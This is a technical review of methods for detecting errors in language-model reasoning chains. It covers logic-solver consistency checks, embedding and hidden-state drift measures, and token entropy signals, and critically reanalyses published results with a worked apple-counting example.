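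*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) applied this procedure to several questions about the same case, rather than to the steps of one chain. The model labelled each queried claim as entailed, contradicted or unknown. Each answer except "unknown" added a formula to the store, and a conflict triggered a revision guided by the clashing formulas. The share of question sets with jointly consistent answers rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Removing contradictions changed accuracy on individual questions only slightly, and accuracy was sometimes a little lower than with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

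### Contradicted, supported and unsupported steps

A satisfiable store means only that its statements don't contradict each other. To check whether a new step follows from the store, the program needs two tests, one with the step added and one with its negation added.

| Store plus the step | Store plus its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Contradicted |
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Supported |
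| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Unsupported |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The store was already inconsistent |

An unsupported step may well be true but doesn't follow from what the store contains, so the verdict depends heavily on what someone put there.

Chain B of the apple problem takes a quarter of 48 to be 14. A translator might write its four steps as sold = 14, left = 34, total = 44 and bags = 22. Each formula sets a different variable, so none of them conflict, and a solver that only looks for contradictions passes the chain. To reject step 1 in this form, the solver needs arithmetic and the problem text, which states that the shop starts with 48 apples and sells a quarter of them. If the translator instead writes the step as 48 ÷ 4 = 14, arithmetic alone is enough.

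| Contents of the store | Chain A (wrong) | Chain B (wrong) | Chain C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the steps only | Step 3 contradicted | No conflict | Step 3 contradicted |
| The same, plus arithmetic and the problem text | Step 3 contradicted | Step 1 contradicted | Step 2 contradicted |

In chain C, step 2 gives 38 apples and step 3 corrects this to 36. If the store holds only the steps, a program that discards any new step that conflicts with the store keeps the 38 and rejects the correction. It then rejects step 4 as well, because that step uses the 36. If the store also holds the problem text, the program rejects the 38 immediately, and the remaining steps are supported.

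However, a store with this much information already implies the answer, 23, so the solver could have answered the question without the chain. Checking the steps adds only the location of the error. It is more useful when the solver can't reach the answer alone, or when the translator can formalize only part of the problem.

### VeriCoT

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses Z3 to test every step of a single chain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step into logic, and Z3 checks whether the store contradicts or entails it. If the store does neither, the language model looks for supporting premises in the question, a source document or common sense. Z3 then checks that these premises don't conflict with the store and that they entail the step.

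In their example, a chain states that Charlie was born in 2005 and then that he is at most 18 in 2023. The second claim follows only once the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. A step is labeled "ungrounded" if the model can't support it and "untranslatable" if the model can't translate it. A chain passes if every step is supported.

Most passes depend on these added premises. Without them, the pass rate on ProofWriter, a set of small logic puzzles, fell from 45.2% to 3.3%. A language model chooses the premises to support the step, so a pass means the chain follows from assumptions the reader still has to accept. A language model acting as judge found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset.

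Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer. Their published rates also determine how often the failed chains were right, and the AUROC of a failed check as a warning of a wrong answer:

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right among passed | Right among failed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 0.72 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 0.52 |
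| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 0.53 |

The claim holds for ProofWriter. On BioASQ and SARA, a failed check predicts a wrong answer barely better than chance. Only about 86 BioASQ chains and 56 SARA chains passed, so the small accuracy advantage of passing chains could be noise. The most common reason for failure was "ungrounded", and a chain can reach the right answer even if one of its steps is unsupported.

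This happened in one of their ProofWriter examples. The chain claims that the only eating relationship is the mouse eating the tiger, but the problem text also says that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT labelled the step ungrounded rather than contradicted, because it adds statements from the problem to its store only when a step needs them, and it hadn't added the sentence about the rabbit. The chain's answer was right anyway.

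A BioASQ example shows a joint inconsistency in a real chain. The chain states that certain membrane channels admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and later that they admit therapeutic macromolecules. These claims contradict each other only if one adds the premise that such macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

Feng and colleagues also gave the verdicts back to the model and asked it to revise its failed chains. The revisions mostly made chains easier to verify. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose by 0.6 and 1.4 points, much less than the pass rate.

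### PARC and ARES

A language model can also judge whether a step follows from its premises, which avoids formulas. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) first ask a model which earlier steps each step depends on. This produces a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. The model then checks each step's mathematics in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. A program then labels a step an "accumulation error" if it is valid in itself but rests on a wrong premise. Step 2 of chain B, "34 apples remain", is an accumulation error.

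On GSM8K, GPT-4o classified 79.8% of steps correctly this way, compared with 68.5% when it saw the whole chain up to the step. Mukherjee and colleagues highlight accuracy gains of 6 to 16 points. In chains with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on accumulation errors rose from 13.2% to 44.9%, so it still missed most of them. Small models also improved, but they raised more false alarms. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the steps of correct chains fell from 91.9% to 65.4%.

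Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced the reference labels. Mukherjee and colleagues inspected 71 samples and disagreed with its error labels in 5. The strongest models found 89% to 98% of the premises that o1-preview had marked, so finding premises seems to be the easier part.

ARES, from You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, addresses the same problem of errors that spread. It judges each step using only the earlier claims that it has found sound. Because those judgements are uncertain, it runs the check many times:

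1. Start with the statements in the problem.
2. Ask a language model for the probability p that the retained claims entail the next step.
3. Keep the step with probability p, and otherwise discard it.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, then score each step by its average p over all runs.

On chain B, a good entailment model would give step 1 a p near zero and almost always discard it. Without the 14 from step 1, step 2 would also score low.

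The method guarantees that, for a chain of 10 steps, 265 runs put every score within 0.1 of its true average with 90% confidence. This guarantee covers only sampling error. If the entailment model is wrong about a step, more runs won't correct the score.

ARES did best on synthetic chains built to contain errors that spread from one step to later ones. With GPT-4o-mini, its macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over sound and unsound steps) was 0.90. The same entailment model scored 0.49 when given all earlier steps, sound or unsound. On DeltaBench, a set of long reasoning chains, ARES scored 0.71 and the entailment model 0.70. You et al. explain that natural datasets contain few spreading errors and don't always label them. On PRMBench, a language model judging the whole chain matched ARES at 0.64, while the pairwise scores from ROSCOE and ReCEval reached at most 0.57.

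### Translation errors look like reasoning errors

The main objection to solvers is that they check the formulas, not the sentences the formulas were translated from. Chain D has no mistakes, but a bad translation can make it fail. If the translator uses one variable, apples, for the count at every stage, then apples = 48 and apples = 36 conflict, even though the shop sold 12 in between.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, call this error induction and describe the opposite failure, silent correction, in which a wrong step becomes a true formula. A translator might read "38 + 10 = 48" in chain A and write total = left + 10, which removes the mistake. To measure both failures, they took mathematical reasoning steps, most of them valid, and altered each one to make it invalid. Eight systems translated the original and altered steps for Lean, a program that checks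 formal proofs, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute the translations.

All four systems fine-tuned for translation often made silent corrections, and those that best preserved valid steps made the most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made significantly fewer. In one case, a fine-tuned system declared x a whole number in a problem that assumes 3ˣ = 5. No whole number satisfies that equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the altered step became provable.

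Estimates of how often translation fails vary with the task. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a manual check of 108 reasoning steps about computer programs found that 90 (83.3%) were translated correctly. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 99% of 25-step chains would contain at least one mistranslated step. *ProofFlow* (2025) reports that 53.3% of proof steps got through its best configuration without an error, and that the translator was the main source of failure. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system for checking students' proofs marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error.

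Newer models translate more faithfully. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a detector for unfaithful translations that flagged only 1.8% of problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. But those were problem statements rather than reasoning steps, and the detector relies on signs such as two different answers both passing, so it can miss other errors. Even if only 2% of steps were mistranslated, about 40% of 25-step chains would contain at least one mistranslation.

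Defenders of solvers can reply that many of these errors are detectable. Some formulas don't run, and *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) counts these separately from formulas that run but have the wrong meaning. When formulas conflict, the minimal unsatisfiable subset narrows the search to a few that a person or model can compare with the original sentences. The prompt in *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) gives the model the conflicting constraints and tells it to either correct a mistranslation or leave them unchanged if the conflict is real.

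This works for error induction because it raises an alarm that someone can investigate. Silent correction raises none, so there is no subset to inspect, and a chain that passes may still contain the error the check was meant to find.

### Satisfiable drift

A model can also break a commitment while the record of its commitments stays consistent. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, calls this satisfiable drift. In his benchmark, a user adds constraints over four to ten turns, such as "Karen sits at position 3", and after every turn the model must return a complete seating plan, schedule or logic-puzzle solution. A program records the constraints in a ledger, and the solver Z3 checks whether they can all be satisfied together. An unsatisfiable ledger counts as a contradiction, and an answer that violates a satisfiable ledger counts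 as drift. In one transcript, the model seats Karen at position 3 in the first turn and at position 4 in the fourth.

The answer contradicts the ledger here. A check of the ledger alone misses the contradiction because the ledger doesn't include the answer, so the fix is to add the answer and check again.

Kawada tested four open-weight models on 816 problems. After a failed check, his repair method gives the model up to two more attempts, along with a description of the failure and, if the ledger is unsatisfiable, a minimal unsatisfiable subset. The method was 1.8 to 15.0 percentage points more accurate than the best method without repair. Nearly all the remaining errors were drift.

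| Model | Wrong answers after repair | Drift | Contradiction | Unsatisfiable-ledger alarms during repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,970 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,504 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 212 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,775 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,117 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 4 |

Kawada concludes that after repair, models rarely contradict themselves but still forget. The last column suggests that they rarely contradicted themselves before repair either. Unsatisfiable ledgers raised only 219 alarms, compared with more than 34,000 for answers that violated the ledger. The largest gain, on gpt-oss-20b, came with only two alarms for unsatisfiable ledgers, so it must have come almost entirely from retries after other failures. When the subsets were put to more use, they repaired little. Of 87 turns in which Qwen3-32B's ledger was unsatisfiable, 17% ended with a satisfiable ledger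 and 7% with a right answer.

The benchmark's design also makes contradictions rare. Its generator accepts only constraints that can all hold together, so an accurate ledger of them is always satisfiable. The few contradictions must come from mistakes in extracting the constraints, and Kawada links Qwen3-32B's higher count to "aggressive constraint extraction".

"Forgetting" is also a doubtful description of the drift. Qwen3-8B got about 28% of first turns wrong even with repair, and those errors count as drift although there was no earlier turn to forget. Another of Kawada's methods, which puts the whole ledger in the prompt, changed accuracy by between −3 and +2.5 points, depending on the model. If forgetting were the main problem, a written reminder should have helped more. Many of the errors are probably failures to solve a puzzle that gets harder with each constraint.

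The shares in the table therefore can't be applied to single reasoning chains. In Kawada's dialogues the commitments come from a user and remain in force, whereas in a chain many of them are the model's own claims, which it can retract for good reason. The extra check on the answer also works for chains, at least for conditions stated in the problem. A chain for the apple problem might calculate that 36 apples remain and then give 18 bags as the answer, ignoring the 10 apples that the shop bought. Its steps don't contradict each other, but a solver with the problem text in its store would reject the 18.

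## Distances between steps in embeddings and hidden states

A logic solver needs every step translated into formal logic, and the translations are often wrong. Another approach turns each step into a vector (a list of numbers) and measures the distance between consecutive vectors. The idea is that the vectors change smoothly when the reasoning is sound, so a jump may mark an error. The vectors can come from a separate embedding model, which turns a piece of text into one vector, or from the hidden states of the model that wrote the chain.

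### One minus the cosine similarity

Developers train embedding models to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The simplest distance between two steps with vectors s₁ and s₂ is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

d(s₁, s₂) = 1 − (s₁ · s₂) / (‖s₁‖ ‖s₂‖)

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) uses this formula to track whether two models in conversation grow more alike. Applied to a reasoning chain, the formula gives one distance for each pair of neighbouring steps.

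Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The vectors here are invented.

| Step | Vector | Distance from "So 36 apples remain" |
|---|---|---|
| So 36 apples remain. | (4, 3) | 0 |
| So 38 apples remain. | (3, 4) | 0.04 |
| Each bag holds 2 apples. | (0, 5) | 0.40 |

All three vectors have length 5. The cosine for the second row is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the distance is 0.04. The cosine for the third row is 15/25 = 0.6, so the distance is 0.4. The distance for the contradiction is therefore one tenth of the distance for a harmless move to the next part of the problem.

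Real embedding models probably produce the same order, because the two statements about remaining apples share every word except the number, whereas the one about bags has a new subject. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested thirteen embedding models on a retrieval task that depended on numbers in the text. They averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They did best on decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. This is probably because training rewards similarity between whole sentences or paragraphs rather than matching details. A sign error, such as x = −3 instead of x = 3, changes very little of the text, so it would probably barely change the distance.

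Changes in wording have a much larger effect. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) gradually altered programming prompts and measured how far the model's explanation moved from its original one. Just hiding the function's name raised the median distance from 0 to about 0.24. More than half of the explanations that moved by 0.30 or more still came with code that passed the original tests, and the paper calls such drift "narrative noise". The pass rate for explanations that moved less would make that figure more informative. Another limitation is that the distances compare explanations for different versions of a prompt, not steps of one chain.

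An embedding model usually reads each step alone, without the problem statement. If chain B of the apple problem has the same wording as the flawless chain D except for the numbers, the distances between steps are nearly the same in both chains.

Comparing only neighbouring steps can also miss a gradual change of subject. Six successive moves of 0.04 in the same direction add up to a distance of 1.13 between the first and last steps. One remedy is to compare every step with a fixed point, such as the answer, but this doesn't seem to identify wrong chains. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step is already highly similar to the final conclusion. In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025), the similarity between the chain so far and the correct answer generally rose as the chain went on, but the curves for right and wrong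 chains hardly separated. A user checking a new chain would not have the correct answer to compare it with.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) applies the same kind of distance to a group of models that read each other's answers over several rounds. It defines an agent's "reasoning drift" as the semantic distance between its outputs in consecutive rounds, computed from embedding similarity. Persistently large drift is supposed to indicate unstable reasoning, but Jamshidi concedes that low drift can also mean the agents are converging on a shared wrong belief. For example, an agent that adopts a false claim in the second round and then repeats it word for word has zero drift from the third round on.

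### Hidden states as a path

Hidden states have one clear advantage over embeddings of isolated steps. When a model writes "38", the problem and all earlier steps are in its context, so its hidden states could reflect the conflict with 36.

The model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. To get one vector per step, researchers choose a layer and either average the states of the step's tokens or take the state of a single token, usually the last. Averaging can dilute a local signal. If "38" is one of ten tokens in a step, its hidden state gets only a tenth of the weight in the average.

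The sequence of step vectors forms a path, and researchers borrow terms from mechanics to describe it. If z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on are the step vectors:

- Velocity is the length of the latest move, ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖.
- Acceleration is the length of the change from one move to the next, ‖zₜ − 2zₜ₋₁ + zₜ₋₂‖.
- Change of direction is the cosine of the angle between the last two moves. It is 1 for straight on, 0 for a right-angle turn and −1 for a reversal.

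| Step | Position | Velocity | Acceleration | Cosine between moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | | | |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | | |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2.24 | 0 |

Step 4 stands out on all three measures because it is a longer move in a new direction. The measures don't show whether the model made a mistake there or just started on the next part of the problem.

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured these distances in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K. They prompted the model to begin every step with the word "Step" and recorded the hidden state just before each of these labels. Between the first two steps, the hidden state moved an average of 170.1 in correct chains and 169.8 in wrong ones, which is not a significant difference. Between the last step and the marker that introduces the answer, it moved 115.0 in correct chains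 and 101.6 in wrong ones, or 0.35 and 0.29 in cosine distance. The wrong chains therefore moved less at the end, contrary to the assumption behind drift scores that more movement signals an error.

The distance between two steps partly reflects how far the solution has progressed. Sun and colleagues could tell from the hidden state which step the model had reached, with over 99% accuracy for step 1 at every layer. A large distance between steps 1 and 2 is therefore normal.

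A classifier trained on the hidden states predicted wrong answers fairly well. Using the last move and the state just before the answer marker, it averaged an AUROC of 0.83 across layers, with a peak of 0.87. Using that state alone, the average was 0.81, so the movement added little. The model has already finished its steps by the answer marker, although Sun and colleagues describe this as prediction in the middle of reasoning. Classifiers limited to the first few steps averaged only 0.61 to 0.63.

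*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) looks for drift in individual attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that carry information between tokens. Its method learns which region of each head's activations is associated with wrong reasoning, then scores a chain by how close its closest step comes to that region. In the same Llama model, only a few heads had an AUROC above 0.65. The four layers examined contain 128 heads, so some of the highest AUROCs may be partly due to chance.

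### GeoReason

The most detailed attempt to find errors from movement in hidden states is GeoReason, which Alvarez and Baheri introduced in *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (May 2026). They expect the hidden states to briefly leave the region of correct steps when the first error occurs. The method uses a "teacher" that has information about which steps are correct and a "student" that learns to imitate the teacher without that information.

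The teacher works as follows:

1. Average the final layer's hidden states over the tokens of each step.
2. Take the steps of this chain whose labels mark them as correct, and compute their mean and spread. Express every step as a displacement from that mean, in units of that spread.
3. Project the result onto the 16 directions that best set first errors apart from correct steps.
4. Compute seven features for each step, which are its position, its distance from the centre, that distance relative to the correct steps, its velocity and acceleration, a running average of their squares, and the change of direction.
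5. Feed the features to a small neural network, which returns the probability that the step is wrong. The first step above a threshold is the predicted first error.

The projection in the third stage is a form of contrastive principal component analysis. Let μ₀ and C₀ be the mean and covariance of the correct steps, and μ₁ and C₁ those of the first errors. The 16 directions are the leading eigenvectors of

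(μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀,

with α set to 1 in the experiments. This favours directions in which first errors lie far from correct steps or vary widely, and it penalizes directions in which correct steps already vary a lot. Alvarez and Baheri prove that this choice is optimal for one measure of separation between the two groups.

On ProcessBench, the teacher had an AUROC of 0.91 for telling wrong steps from correct ones. The second stage uses the true labels of the chain the teacher is scoring, so the result doesn't measure how well it could detect errors in unlabeled chains. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge this, calling the teacher a "diagnostic upper bound" on the signal in hidden states.

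The bound may be very loose. Suppose hidden states held no information about correctness, so that every step was a random point. In a chain with three correct steps, the mean of those three would still lie closer to them than to the other steps, because it was computed from them. Relative to the variance of the points, the expected squared distance from the mean would be 2/3 for a correct step and 4/3 for a wrong one. In 16 independent dimensions, ranking steps by this distance would give an AUROC of about 0.91. The match with the teacher's score is a coincidence, since real hidden states aren't random points and chains differ in length, but it shows that a high score is possible here without any signal. If a chain has only one correct step, the spread is zero and the formula divides by a tiny constant, which makes the distance from the centre very large for every other step.

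Alvarez and Baheri also report that the teacher works equally well across models. Trained on Qwen, Llama or Mistral and tested on any of the three, it had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.92, and they conclude that it captures something intrinsic to reasoning errors. However, the teacher receives the labels for each test chain, whichever model is being tested. The coordinates of one model's hidden states also don't correspond to those of another, so directions learned on Qwen should mean little in Llama. Either the projection was refitted for each model, or the directions matter less than the label-based centring. The teacher was less stable across datasets. When its training data excluded ProcessBench, its AUROC there fell to 0.59 even with the labels, so the label leak doesn't guarantee a high score.

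The student is the version that someone could actually use. It is a neural network that reads the hidden states of the whole chain in both directions, trained on the step labels and the teacher's probabilities. On ProcessBench, it compares with the other methods like this:

| Method | AUROC for wrong steps | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (uses the chain's labels) | 0.910 | 68.7% |
| Student | 0.750 | 34.4% |
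| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.678 | 24.4% |
| Attention scores | 0.619 | 43.8% |
| Token entropy | 0.571 | 46.3% |
| Token perplexity | 0.512 | 43.2% |

The student ranks steps better by AUROC than any other method that works without labels, but it finds the first error less often than token entropy, which requires no training. The AUROC counts every step after the first error as wrong, so a score that simply rises towards the end of each chain partly matches the labels. Alvarez and Baheri don't report a baseline that uses only a step's position. On the first-error measure, a method that rarely flags an error may score higher because it is right about chains with no error, so token entropy's lead doesn't necessarily mean that it locates errors better.

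The student's AUROC was between 0.334 and 0.585 when it was tested on a model other than the one it was trained on. Four of the six combinations were below 0.5, which is worse than chance. This is unsurprising because the student takes raw hidden states as input, and a user could train a separate student for each model. A change of dataset is harder to plan for. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the student's AUROC on that dataset was between 0.51 and 0.63.

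The student's best result was on PRM800K, where it had an AUROC of 0.998 and found 92.9% of first errors, better than the teacher that has access to the labels. It may have done this by detecting where each chain ends. If the PRM800K chains in this experiment end at the first labelled mistake, the wrong step is always the last one, and a network that reads in both directions can detect the last step.

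### When the geometry can find an error

Alvarez and Baheri also prove a theorem about finding the first error. It scores each step by its average squared distance from the correct steps, counting velocity and acceleration as well as position. The theorem has three conditions:

- Correct steps before the error rarely score far above their typical level, μ.
- The first error scores at least μ + γ, with probability at least 1 − β.
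- The measured scores up to the first error are all within γ/4 of their true values, with probability at least 1 − α (a different α from the one in the projection).

With a threshold halfway between μ and μ + γ, the first step to cross it is then the first error with probability at least

1 − α − β − (τ − 1)q.

Here τ is the position of the first error, and q is a bound on the chance that a correct step scores high enough to cause a false alarm. If α and β are each 0.05 and q is 0.01, the guarantee is 84% for an error at step 7 but only 29% at step 62, because each earlier step is another chance for a false alarm.

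The theorem depends mainly on the second condition, which assumes that the error stands out, so it can't show that errors do stand out. Alvarez and Baheri therefore state that if a model makes an error while its hidden states still look like those of correct reasoning, no detector that uses only the geometry of hidden states can be guaranteed to locate the error.

In the projected space, 83.9% of first-error steps lie more than one standard deviation from the centre of the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of later steps. The paper offers this as evidence that errors stand out, but it doesn't give the share for correct steps, and one standard deviation is not a strict threshold. If the space were two-dimensional and the correct steps normally distributed, about 61% of them would also lie that far from the centre.

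It is plausible, though, that later steps return towards the centre. In chain B, the measured distance could rise at the miscalculation in step 1 and then fall, even though every later count is wrong.

### Change from token to token

Another study from May 2026 suggests that more movement can be a sign of correct reasoning. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how far each layer's hidden state moves between neighbouring tokens, rather than between steps. They first compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special training for long reasoning. Qwen's hidden states moved more in correct chains than in incorrect ones, mostly near the end of the text and in the higher layers. The difference was small in Llama.

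They then tested seven models. The table gives AUROCs for average movement, where values above 0.5 mean that right chains tend to move more.

| Model | Reasoning model | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Yes | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | 0.37 | 0.33 |
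| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The relation is reversed in the two non-reasoning models, where wrong chains tend to move more. With all five reasoning models, a user who treated large movement as a warning would be wrong more often than right.

The Llama result also conflicts with that of Sun and colleagues, who used the same model and problems but found that correct chains moved further. They measured late moves between whole steps at the final layer, whereas Furuya and Tanimura averaged over all tokens and layers. The two studies also used different prompts. Whether correct or incorrect chains move more therefore depends on how the researcher defines movement.

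Furuya and Tanimura propose a refined score, StALT, which gives more weight to layers where a token's hidden state changes most from the previous layer. On MATH-500, it reached 0.78, 0.69 and 0.74 for the three Qwen3 models. In practice, the weighting seems to select a single layer for each token. For Qwen3-1.7B, picking only the top layer gave the same result as the standard setting to four decimal places. Counting tokens and predicting that shorter chains are right did about as well as StALT, although StALT still had some predictive value among chains of similar length.

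They also conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement rather than its direction, because versions based on cosine similarity often scored below chance on reasoning models. But similarity is high when little changes, so a high similarity should predict the opposite of a large distance. For the Qwen3 models on GSM8K, the similarity between neighbouring tokens scored 0.16 to 0.19. Reversing the sign gives 0.81 to 0.84, as good as the movement scores in the table, so direction appears to be about as informative as size.

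More movement doesn't always accompany better reasoning, even within one model. Turning on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain before answering, raised both StALT and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it raised accuracy but lowered StALT. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that the model uses many tokens in these longer GPQA-Diamond chains to recall facts, which lowers the average.

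### A late turn towards confidence

Distances show how far a hidden state has moved but not what the movement means. In *From Stories to Features* (October 2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues address this by matching directions to concepts. For each of 1,036 concepts, they had language models write pairs of stories, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. They ran the stories through a model and subtracted the average hidden state of one group from that of the other, which gives a vector pointing from, say, certainty towards uncertainty. The cosine between this vector and the hidden state at any token indicates how strongly the concept is present.

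They applied the vectors to 698 chains from Qwen3-8B, one for each of 500 MATH-500 problems and 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. To compare chains of different lengths, they divided each into 50 equal intervals. Right and wrong chains began at similar levels on two uncertainty vectors. The right chains then stayed less uncertain and turned sharply towards confidence near the end, while the wrong ones remained uncertain. Right chains were also more closely aligned with a vector for keeping track of intermediate results, the closest of these concepts to the absence of drift.

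This agrees with the token-level study, where correct chains from a Qwen3 model also changed more near the end. It suggests that more movement might go with correct answers because the model is settling on a conclusion.

Part of the difference may come from chains that never reached a conclusion. Of the 127 wrong chains, 63 were still in the reasoning stage when generation stopped. There is little reason to expect a turn towards confidence in the last interval of an unfinished chain. Scherbakov and colleagues don't report the curves without these chains.

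Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading on a vector can come from a related direction instead of the named concept, so the vectors' names require some caution. For example, the opposite pole of one of the two uncertainty vectors is "smooth confident prose over cracks", which means the right chains turned towards a direction named for hiding flaws. The average curves also don't show how well the turn would identify an individual wrong answer. A chain that reaches a wrong answer without hesitation, as chain B does, might make the same turn.

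## Changes in token probabilities and uncertainty along a chain

Next-token probabilities are easier to get than hidden states, because some companies return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. A drift score can use these probabilities to measure how uncertain the model is at each position or how much its prediction changes from one position to the next. Some published scores combine the two measures, and in the clearest test so far, nearly all the predictive power came from the uncertainty measure.

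### Entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence

If a model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the entropy of its prediction P is

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and ln n when n tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two predictions P and Q differ. If M is their average, (P + Q)/2, then

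JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2.

JSD is 0 when the predictions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.693, when they have no tokens in common.

Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary has to write "36 apples" in the apple problem. It may put nearly all its probability on "36", or split it between "36" and "38". In both cases, it then puts nearly all its probability on "apples".

| Prediction | "36" | "38" | "apples" | Entropy |
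|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, model sure | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Number, model torn | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Next word | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

The JSD between the model's predictions for the number and for the next word is 0.46 if the model gave one number a high probability, and 0.37 if it split the probability between a right and a wrong number. Such a split therefore raises the entropy but lowers the JSD. When the model predicts "36" with high probability and then "apples" with high probability, its prediction has changed almost completely, which happens all the time in fluent text. If the model gave its first choice a probability of 0.99 each time, the JSD would be 0.66, close to the maximum.

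Entropy can also be high for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. If a model gives "So", "Then" and "Now" equal probabilities as the first word of a sentence, the entropy is ln 3, or 1.10. That is higher than the 0.95 for the choice between 36 and 38, although the opening word has no effect on the answer.

### The instability signal

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, add the two quantities together. Their instability signal at token t is

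Iₜ = JSD(pₜ, pₜ₋₁) + λH(pₜ),

with λ set to 1. The score for the whole chain is the highest value of Iₜ. They want to catch the moment when a model "loses the thread", so they use the maximum, which picks up a brief spike that an average would dilute. They call each position a "step", but these steps are single tokens.

The method needs one chain and no training. Chen and colleagues compute both terms from the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. They tested it on GSM8K and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

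| Model | GSM8K: right answers | GSM8K: AUROC | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43% | 0.67 | 48% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 0.69 | 63% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 0.69 | 70% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30% | 0.71 | 41% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42% | 0.64 | 54% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 0.64 | 68% | 0.65 |

All twelve AUROCs are above chance, but none is high. The HotpotQA scores mostly measure how uncertain the model was while writing its answer, rather than drift in reasoning, because the prompt asked for a short, direct answer. For five of the six models, using only the first 50 tokens gave the same HotpotQA AUROC to three decimal places.

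The GSM8K results have a different problem, because some of the "reasoning failures" are probably unfinished chains. Chen and colleagues capped generation at 128 new tokens in their main runs and graded the last number in the output. If the cap cut off the flawless chain D after "36 + 10 = 46 apples", its answer would be taken as 46 and marked wrong. This may have happened often, since Qwen2.5 7B was right on only 50% of the problems while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B was right on 71%. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy also varied between runs for unexplained reasons, from 12% on the first 300 problems in one run to 43% on the full set of 1,319 in another.

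### What the shift adds to the uncertainty

Chen and colleagues evaluated each part of their signal separately on those 300 problems, using Llama 3.2 1B without random sampling. Each score is the highest value that one quantity reaches in the chain.

| Quantity | AUROC, whole chain | AUROC, first 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| JSD plus entropy | 0.657 | 0.664 |
| Entropy alone | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| Change in entropy between tokens | 0.563 | 0.544 |
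| JSD alone | 0.511 | 0.418 |

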